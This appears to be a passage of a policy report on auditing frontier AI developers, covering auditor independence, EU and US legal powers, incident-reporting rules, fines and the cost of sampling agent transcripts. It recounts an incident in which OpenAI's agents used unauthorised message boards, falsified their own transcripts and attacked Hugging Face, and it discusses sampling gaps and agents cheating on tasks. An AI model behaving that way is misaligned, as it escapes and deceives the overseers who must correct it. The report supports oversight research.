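Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

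This is strong evidence that an audit market can fail badly when companies choose and pay their auditors, and that different rules can fix it. It does not show that a pooled fund would be enough, because the experiment changed all the rules at once, and the repeat readings may have caused much of the improvement. A second team could similarly repeat an AI auditor's tests and transcript searches, but it would be harder to check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is very low this way.

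The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Koivula and Tlaie write that empirical work shows financial dependence systematically biasing auditors towards management, but DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant sign of this. In a sample of more than 1,000 financially distressed US companies, auditors who earned more from other services were not significantly less likely to warn that a client might go out of business. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. It also offers little reassurance about AI, because an accounting firm that misses a failing client can face lawsuits and lose its licence, and no comparable licence exists for AI evaluators.

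### How an insider can become a captive

An embedded evaluator can be honest and still lose independence. After sharing an office with company staff who are friendly, busy and often right, the evaluator may start to find their explanations sufficient and feel rude asking for another dataset. The evaluator also knows that a blunt report could make it harder to get access next time, and that a job at the company would pay far more than one at a non-profit.

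Auditors' dependence on developers for access is probably the strongest of these pressures, and none of the payment arrangements removes it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but provided four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a legal mandate.

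Other professions have rules against the remaining pressures on auditors. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's financial audit must hand the audit to another partner after five years, and auditors generally have to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. The rules also bar audit firms from direct business partnerships with their clients and from most consulting for them, so an accounting firm with Accenture's ties to Anthropic could not audit Anthropic's accounts. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

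Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate between companies as well. They recommend a "four-eyes" rule, under which a second person checks important work, and a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. They also warn that many qualified assessors used to work at AI companies and may hold stock they can't sell for years.

A drawback of rotation is that a new assessor needs months to learn where a company keeps its records and which explanations to doubt. There may also be too few qualified organisations to rotate. A practical compromise would be to keep the same organisation for several years but change the individuals on site, and to have a colleague who has never worked on site review the draft.

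Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, a measure that Reuters' source described, would work against all this. It would protect trade secrets, but a small organisation with a single developer to study would have no other to turn to if that developer withdrew its access. The organisation would also lose the chance to notice that a practice one company calls normal is unusual elsewhere. Separate teams for each developer, with no shared files, could protect most of the same secrets and leave the organisation free to stop working with either company.

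## The legal powers that exist and those proposed

Every review of a frontier developer described so far depended on the company's consent. A legal power would let someone require a review even if the company refused. This matters most for models that a company never releases, because no customer or outside tester will come across them.

The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

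No federal statute does the same. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers above a certain size to hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees.

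The bill's prospects are unclear. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

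The July text would stop states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. If that text became law, Illinois's audits might never begin. The rewritten version would displace only state laws that are less strict than its own requirements.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal power, so an auditor whom a company turns away cannot enforce it in court.

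| Power | Who holds it now | Does it reach a model the developer never released? |
|---|---|---|
| Require records | European Commission; California, for a few documents | Doubtful in the EU; partly in California |
| Demand documents | European Commission; US congressional committees, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Doubtful in the EU; yes in the US |
| Question staff | The same US bodies, by subpoena | Yes |
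| Enter premises | Police with a warrant, but no AI regulator | Only in a criminal investigation |
| Test models | European Commission | Doubtful |
| Protect informants | California and the EU | Yes in California; less clear in the EU |
| Make companies publish | California and the EU | Only in general terms |
| Penalise | European Commission; California's attorney general | Doubtful in the EU; yes in California |

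The doubt about the EU comes from the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, say that the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. They also say that models posing "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a developer and the Commission could each cite the recitals in their favour.

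### Keeping records and handing them over

The AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model, and a developer based outside the EU must have a representative who keeps that documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. The Code adds a five-year requirement for material gathered about a serious incident. These requirements cover descriptions of the work, but not most of the underlying transcripts. SB 53 makes a developer keep whatever it redacts from its published documents for five years, which also excludes the logs.

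The FRONTIER Act would come closer by requiring a very large developer and its licensed verifier to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. This would preserve the transcripts the verifier relied on, but the developer could still delete the ones nobody had sampled, which a later investigator with a new question would need.

The bill also omits its record-keeping subsection from the list of subsections whose violation would bring a civil penalty. This may be a drafting error, because the list includes a subsection that mostly concerns state attorneys general. The US Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, but the order could not restore logs that had already been deleted.

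General criminal law fills part of the gap. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, anyone who destroys records intending to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The offence applies to AI companies, but it requires intent, so it would not normally cover a company that routinely deletes its transcripts every month.

Where records exist, the European Commission can demand a model's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and can fine a developer that supplies misleading answers. In the United States, the FTC can order a company to answer written questions without first accusing it of anything. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating a possible breach of SB 53.

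Congress probably has the widest reach. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on, whether or not a model is on sale, and a confidentiality agreement is no defence. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities have promised many investigations of technology companies and are expected to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could ask OpenAI for the transcripts and training records that METR's agreement left out. It would need technical help to read them, and a dispute over a refused subpoena can outlast the Congress that issued it.

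The proposal that deals most directly with past training is a copyright bill from Representative Madeleine Dean and Senator Peter Welch, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out which of their works a developer trained on. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A safety law could adopt a similar rule. A developer that deleted its training logs would then have to show that the run was safe, so developers would have much less reason to delete them.

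### Questioning staff, entering premises and testing models

The US bodies that can demand documents can generally also compel testimony. An employee may refuse to answer a question if the answer could incriminate them, but a company has no such right. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors "timely access" to personnel, records and systems. A developer that blocked an interview could face a fine, but the bill neither requires employees to answer questions nor penalizes them for lying to the auditor.

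No AI regulator can enter a developer's offices uninvited. The Commission's competition officials can make unannounced inspections and copy files, and the Digital Services Act provides for inspections of very large online platforms, but neither the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models nor the FRONTIER Act provides a similar power. AAL-4, the highest assurance level described earlier, depends on unannounced inspections, so it lacks a legal basis as well as the technology it needs.

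The US Constitution would allow Congress to give officials the power to inspect AI developers and demand their documents, within limits. Officials usually need a warrant to inspect a business. They can sometimes do without one in "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four of these, including mining and firearms dealing. AI development is unlikely to qualify as a fifth. Congress could still authorise inspections under an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant based on a reasonable inspection plan, without evidence of a crime. The legal test for demanding documents is easier to meet. A demand generally need only be within the agency's authority, relevant and not too burdensome, and the company can object to a judge before handing anything over.

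A federal reporting duty has covered unreleased models before. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make developers report on very large training runs, including planned ones, and on the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Only the Commission has a clear regulatory power to test a general-purpose model. If documents are not enough to establish compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. In principle this allows retrospective testing, but only if the developer still has the version in question, and no law requires developers to keep old checkpoints.

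Federal testing of frontier AI models is voluntary in the United States. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported in June 2026 that an executive order from President Trump had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works with several developers by agreement. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory testing through the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models for testing before putting them on the market. A developer that kept a model for its own use could apparently avoid the test.

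### Proposals for a standing investigator

Two oversight bodies have been proposed but not created. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the board that investigates air accidents. In 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues put a bill before the U.S. Congress to create an AI Safety Review Office, though the office would mainly have overseen frontier models before they caused harm.

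The United States briefly had a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Set up in 2022, it investigated major breaches and published a highly critical report on Microsoft. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena power and some protection from dismissal.

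Two newer ideas come closer to providing for retrospective audits. Lau and colleagues report that a cross-party group of House members launched an AI caucus in November 2026 that plans to assess the causes of serious incidents. A caucus cannot compel evidence, so it will rely on its members' contacts. Of the current proposals, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a power to order a retrospective audit. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including after an incident or to check an earlier finding. A licensed verifier would carry out the assessment with the bill's full rights of access.

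### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Yet Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this reporting duty.

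The reason lies in the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) sets out three kinds of incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves "catastrophic" for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
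- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

"Loss of control" fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but nobody was hurt. The statute's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

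The fourth category is harder to judge. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. But the developer decides first whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk hasn't.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition on purpose. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting trivial events but excludes near misses, which are the best opportunity to fix a fault before it injures anyone. The narrower definition also fits poorly with the California Legislature's own findings in *California SB 53* (2025), which state that timely reports let the government respond when models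 develop capabilities that "may pose a threat".

The FRONTIER Act drops the condition that a loss of control or theft of weights must cause injury before developers have to report it. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would have to state whether it involved internal use. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and the 72 hours would start only once the developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own agents were responsible. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour limit.

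Europe's Code might have covered part of the incident. Its signatories, including OpenAI, commit to submitting an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But only a small share of the agents ran on a public model, so the doubt about whether the Code covers unreleased models would apply to most of the attack.

Even when nothing has gone wrong, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state the quarterly summaries of risk from internal models mentioned earlier. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that a developer can specify another reasonable schedule. The state receives the developer's conclusions without the evidence behind them, and the office that receives them has no power under SB 53 to audit the developer.

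### Protecting people who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a model exists. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers disclosures about unreleased models, because catastrophic risk includes risk from developing or using a model internally. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

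The enacted whistleblower section protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although MultiState (2025) describes it as covering employees and contractors. An engineer in another team who noticed an undeclared training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The section also protects disclosures only to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which excludes outside evaluators such as METR. After the three dismissals at OpenAI, this looks like a serious omission, whatever the truth about those cases. Adding accredited auditors to the permitted recipients would be a small change.

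In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 that would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. The June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act would also have protected AI employees who speak up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft later became separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section.

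### What a company may withhold

A company usually cannot refuse a regulator's demand for information by calling it a trade secret. The regulator must protect the information, however, so trade secrecy limits the public's access more than the regulator's. US officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe the owner compensation if it discloses such data after promising to keep it confidential.

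Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would see unredacted material, but a developer could make them work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would have to publish it with redactions and explain what kind of information it had removed. If the report came from a licensed verifier, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would then read the original and decide.

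That is an improvement on the voluntary agreements, in which the developer made the final decision about non-public information. But the developer would still decide first what to redact, and the bill gives the auditor no right to publish anything itself. The bill is also confusing about the annual audit, because one clause gives officials a redacted copy of the report while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

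California will publish an annual report on incidents from 2027, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to California Legislature staff. Laws that compel publication face challenges under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Requirements to publish dates, test results and incident counts are probably safer, since courts are more tolerant of required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial.

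Legal privilege is harder to overcome. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so emailing a transcript to a lawyer does not make it privileged, though an analysis of the transcript might be. After an incident, a company can have its lawyers commission the investigation and then claim that the findings are privileged, but courts do not always accept this. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

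Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold privileged material from auditors, because sharing it voluntarily may cost them the right to withhold it from people who are suing them. A statute could remove that reason by stating that disclosure to an auditor does not waive privilege. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and courts would be unlikely to read its broad language on access as abolishing privilege. Congressional committees, however, claim the right to decide for themselves whether to respect attorney-client privilege.

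### How regulators check financial auditors

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, provides this oversight by inspecting the firms that audit listed companies. The Board can require these firms to produce their working papers and give testimony, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to subpoena documents from the companies they audit. Auditors must keep their papers for seven years, and a company's directors and officers may not mislead them.

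| | US financial audits | Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the auditor | A dedicated board | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Keeping the auditor's papers | Seven years | At least five years |
| Misleading the auditor | Illegal for directors and officers | No specific offence |
| Sanctions on a bad auditor | Fines, suspension or a ban | Loss of licence |
| Lawsuits against the auditor | Possible | Barred, except over death or serious injury from wilful misconduct |

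The most questionable part of the bill is the verifier's immunity from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed. Without this immunity, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers, and then nobody would take the job. But the immunity removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful, and the bill doesn't replace it with a civil fine. The main deterrent to carelessness would be the threat of losing a licence, which an official might hesitate to carry out if only two or three verifiers existed.

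The licensing model came from the states. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes it, welcomed the federal bill. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney drafted it in 2025, had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits, whereas the FRONTIER Act would shield the verifier. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 took a lighter approach. As drafted in 2025, it required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a developer's customers check who an auditor is, but it would not give the auditor access to the developer's premises.

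### Whether a fine can deter

Penalties are supposed to make companies behave before an auditor arrives. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard argument in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the violation, *F* is the fine, and *G* is the gain.

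SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces, according to O'Melveny. With a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. If reporting an incident would force a large developer to stop 100,000 chips for a week, hiding it would save $33.6 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would not deter the developer, because it is only about 3% of that saving.

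The other laws look better when applied to the same example. The table assumes that the developer conceals the incident for a year and has annual worldwide revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $33.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million | 9.2% |
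| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion | 2.2% |

The daily fine grows for as long as the company stays silent, so a company that has already broken the rule still has a reason to confess. These amounts are maximums, however, and a court or regulator would often impose much less.

The argument also depends on someone being able to estimate *p*, the chance of detection. Audits at the two lowest assurance levels cannot detect an undisclosed training run, which is the violation that matters most, so *p* for that violation may be close to zero. Better audits and larger fines are partial substitutes, since doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine.

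Deterrence has little effect on accidents that a company did not choose, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A fine can encourage a company to monitor its agents more carefully, but it can also discourage it from looking if it expects to be punished for whatever it finds. Laws can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

The formula does not cover the largest gains and harms. A company that expects to automate AI research before its rivals may value the lead at more than any fine, and may expect the rivals to cheat if it does not. A fine also cannot take more than the company owns, so a developer worth $1 trillion that risks $10 trillion of harm to others can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Shareholders pay the fine, while the executive who made the decision may already have left. Personal liability would help with that.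 The FRONTIER Act includes prison sentences of up to ten years, but only for wilful violations of an emergency order.

### Whether review comes too late

The main objection to retrospective audits is that they cannot undo irreversible harm. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, neither a report on its training six months later nor a fine will bring back the people who died. After a large enough catastrophe, the company may no longer exist to pay the fine.

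This is a decisive objection to relying on retrospective audits alone. How strongly it counts against having them at all depends on whether disasters come with warnings. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who read a good sample of June's transcripts might well have found the boards, and OpenAI could then have shut them down before the attack. This is only one case, and the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage would leave no such evidence, and only testing beforehand or monitoring in real time could stop it.

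A late finding can also prevent harm only if somebody can act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to find a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Disobeying the suspension would carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Fathom wants the government to have milder tools that it can use before a catastrophe is imminent, such as pressing a company to close a gap in its safeguards.

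That criticism seems right. A retrospective audit will mostly find weak monitoring, excessive permissions or badly designed rewards, and few such findings would justify an emergency order. The bill requires a very large developer to say within 14 days how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. But if the opinion is unfavourable and no catastrophe is imminent, the July text does not let the Under Secretary order the repair.

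## Whether auditing capacity can keep pace with the work to be reviewed

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, but in late 2026 few organisations could carry one out. A single incident can also leave auditors with more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

### How much there is to read

For its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from agents that had used the main message board. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. One agent was still assigning work to others two days after it joined the board. The storage area that held the board contained about 20 million files and directories.

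Suppose each transcript had three million tokens, at four tokens to every three words. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so one transcript would take about 19 working days and all 1,300 would take about 110 years.

Other searches have covered far more transcripts, though probably shorter ones. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million after its own incidents, about 7,000 times as many as METR had. These figures come from individual searches, so they don't show how fast the total number of transcripts is growing. METR found in November, according to ETV Bharat, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the total is rising. But a company could improve its models faster without running more agents.

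Reading text also costs much more than storing it. The illustrative developer from the section on records runs 10,000 agents and can store a year of their text for another year for about $91,000. At $1 per million tokens, having a model read that text once would cost about $95 million, or 60% of the cost of running the agents. A cheaper model would reduce the bill, but an auditor usually needs more than one pass.

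### What the Hugging Face investigation took

The investigation of the attack is the best available measure of what one serious case requires. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises, or 18 person-days, and did more writing between visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for access to a developer's models. By the estimates given earlier, the same amount of money would buy a complete audit at the lowest assurance level.

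They also needed OpenAI to let them use its models faster. The limit was 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit. At METR's request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. The team ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. At three million tokens per transcript, twelve searches would take almost 20 hours at the original limit and about two hours at the final one. On a two-day visit, the higher limit lets investigators ask many more questions.

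With the higher limit, METR was short of people instead of computing. It did not have time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

The credits averaged about $308 per transcript. This figure is crude, because the team examined some transcripts many times and spent part of the money on earlier, smaller sets. But if it held for larger archives, examining a million transcripts as closely would cost $308 million.

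### How many people could do it

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) gives recent figures for two evaluators, METR and Vals AI. Vals AI is a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks. The table also includes the teams that METR and Apollo Research have placed inside developers.

| Organisation | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million in contributions | 2024 |
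| METR | About $71 million in commitments, raised over six months | August 2026 |
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | October 2026 |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Six people | From October 2026 |
| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Six people for four months | From November 2026 |
| Vals AI | From 8 to about 30 staff | During 2026 |

METR's funding has grown quickly. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million well in 2026, or about $15 million in total, and by August METR had raised nearly five times that total. Growth from $13.6 million to $71 million in about two years means doubling every ten months. The comparison is loose, because donors may pay the commitments over several years.

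Hiring does not appear to be METR's main difficulty either. Its progress report for March to June 2026 describes new researchers from leading PhD programmes and strong interest from candidates. METR is unlikely to dwell on failed recruitment in a report to supporters, but it evidently could find some good people. It may be harder to find people who have carried out large training runs and have no financial stake in a developer.

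Much of the work falls on one organisation, METR. In October and November, it published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. It also finished a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. At the same time, it was investigating Anthropic's security incidents, as Tom's Guide notes, and preparing to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system of outside assessment at Anthropic, in which METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. If METR made a serious mistake or lost a developer's trust, no other organisation could quickly replace it.

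Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors at the largest banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they can now read. This is his opinion, and he offers no data from Anthropic to support it. But his proposal to add evaluators as models become more capable seems sensible, since wider access gives auditors more to read.

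Auditors have to spend part of any new money on security and testing materials rather than on review itself. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets will have to spend more on security as it grows. Testing materials can be expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one evaluator wanted to test whether models could exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

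AI companies supply METR with access and tokens, so a developer can increase an auditor's capacity tenfold in less than three weeks, as the Hugging Face case showed. The developer could presumably reduce that capacity just as fast.

### What other industries suggest

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated how many auditors a government would need by comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, including those for aircraft, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the accounts of listed companies. They rated each regime on factors such as the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information and the number of firms in the market. They then looked at how much of the auditing public bodies did and how many people those bodies employed.

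Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious and a few firms dominated the market, as with nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of it where there were many firms and the risks were better understood, as with radio devices. Stein and colleagues thought frontier AI might belong in the first group. They scaled the staff of each public body to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion, and concluded that a government might need hundreds of full-time auditors. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. On that basis, METR could investigate about four threats at once if all its staff were auditors.

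They call these estimates rough, with good reason. They acknowledge that an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing it needs, and they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. The AI industry has also grown since 2024, so the same method would now give larger numbers. The estimates are more useful for their order of magnitude, which suggests that a team of six is far smaller than governments consider normal for technologies that could do comparable harm.

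Stein and colleagues also suggest a way to use scarce specialists. Public bodies would run the model tests that need deep access and sensitive information, while private firms under public supervision would do most audits of governance and security, which draw on skills that other industries already have. The specialists could then concentrate on models and training. This would ease the shortage but not end it, because reading agents' transcripts is among the jobs that ordinary auditors are least prepared for.

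### What a sample can find

No auditor will read everything, so much depends on how the auditor chooses what to read. If a developer has a million transcripts and ten of them contain a serious violation, an auditor who reads 1,300 at random has about a 1.3% chance of picking at least one of the ten, according to the sampling formula derived earlier.

For larger samples the formula needs a small change, because the auditor will not read the same transcript twice. If the auditor reads a share *s* of the archive, the chance of missing all ten is about

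(1 − *s*)^10.

This falls to 5% when *s* is 0.26, so a 95% chance of finding at least one violation requires reading about 259,000 transcripts. Reviewing them at $308 each would cost about $80 million, more than METR raised in its record six months. An auditor who recognises only half of the violations they read would need to read 52% of the archive for the same chance.

Random sampling is much more likely to detect an incident when many agents are involved. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If their transcripts were scattered through a million others, a random sample of 1,300 would have a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

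For rarer violations, the auditor can first review the transcripts that seem most likely to contain them. Suppose an automated filter flags 20,000 of the million transcripts, and these contain eight of the ten violations.

| How the auditor chooses | Chance of finding a violation in 1,300 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole archive | 1.3% | 259,000 |
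| At random from the flagged transcripts, which include eight violations | 42% | 6,200 |
| At random from the flagged transcripts, which include none | 0% | No number is enough |

The filter reduces the work by a factor of about 40 if it is based on the right signs. Otherwise, the auditor can read every flagged transcript, find no violations, and be unable to tell whether the archive contains none or the filter missed them.

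OpenAI's first selection of transcripts shows that this can happen unintentionally. OpenAI searched for signs of the known break-in, which gave METR only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later search, for any agent that had used the message board, worked better because it required much less knowledge of what the agents had done there.

An auditor can guard against a bad filter by also reading some of the transcripts it did not flag, but a small random sample gives only limited protection. If all 300 transcripts in a random sample are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain a violation. In the example, that still allows for almost 9,800 transcripts with violations. The sample can therefore reveal that the filter is missing a common problem, but it will probably not include either of the two violations the filter missed.

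### If the work grows faster than the auditors

Suppose the work to be reviewed doubles every four months and auditing capacity doubles every twelve. After *t* months, the work has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) and capacity by 2^(*t*/12). The gap between them has grown by

2^(*t*/4) ÷ 2^(*t*/12) = 2^(*t*/6),

so it doubles every six months.

| Months from now | Work | Capacity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
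| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 36 | 512 | 8 | 64 |

Both growth rates are assumptions. METR's fundraising is roughly consistent with the assumed growth in capacity, but new funding does not immediately produce experienced staff. The growth rate for work is a round number chosen to illustrate the problem, and the result is sensitive to it. If the work doubled every six months instead, the gap after two years would be fourfold.

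A sixteenfold gap does not necessarily make audits sixteen times worse. For example, an auditor might be able to read 259,000 transcripts today, just enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten violations in an archive of a million. Two years later, the archive might hold 64 million transcripts, of which the auditor could read about a million.

If violations still occur at a rate of ten per million transcripts, the archive contains 640 of them, and the auditor can easily read the about 299,000 transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the whole archive still contains only ten violations, the same chance requires reading 26% of it, or 16.6 million transcripts, which is sixteen times what the auditor can read.

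Auditors could therefore keep track of common faults, such as agents that routinely cheat on difficult tasks, even if they could review only a small fraction of the work. But they would lose the ability to find rare events, and a single attempt to copy a model's weights out of the company could matter more than thousands of cases of cheating. They would also be unable to keep up if they had to find every violation, which they would need to do before telling a developer that it had fixed them all.

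### Using AI to read the transcripts

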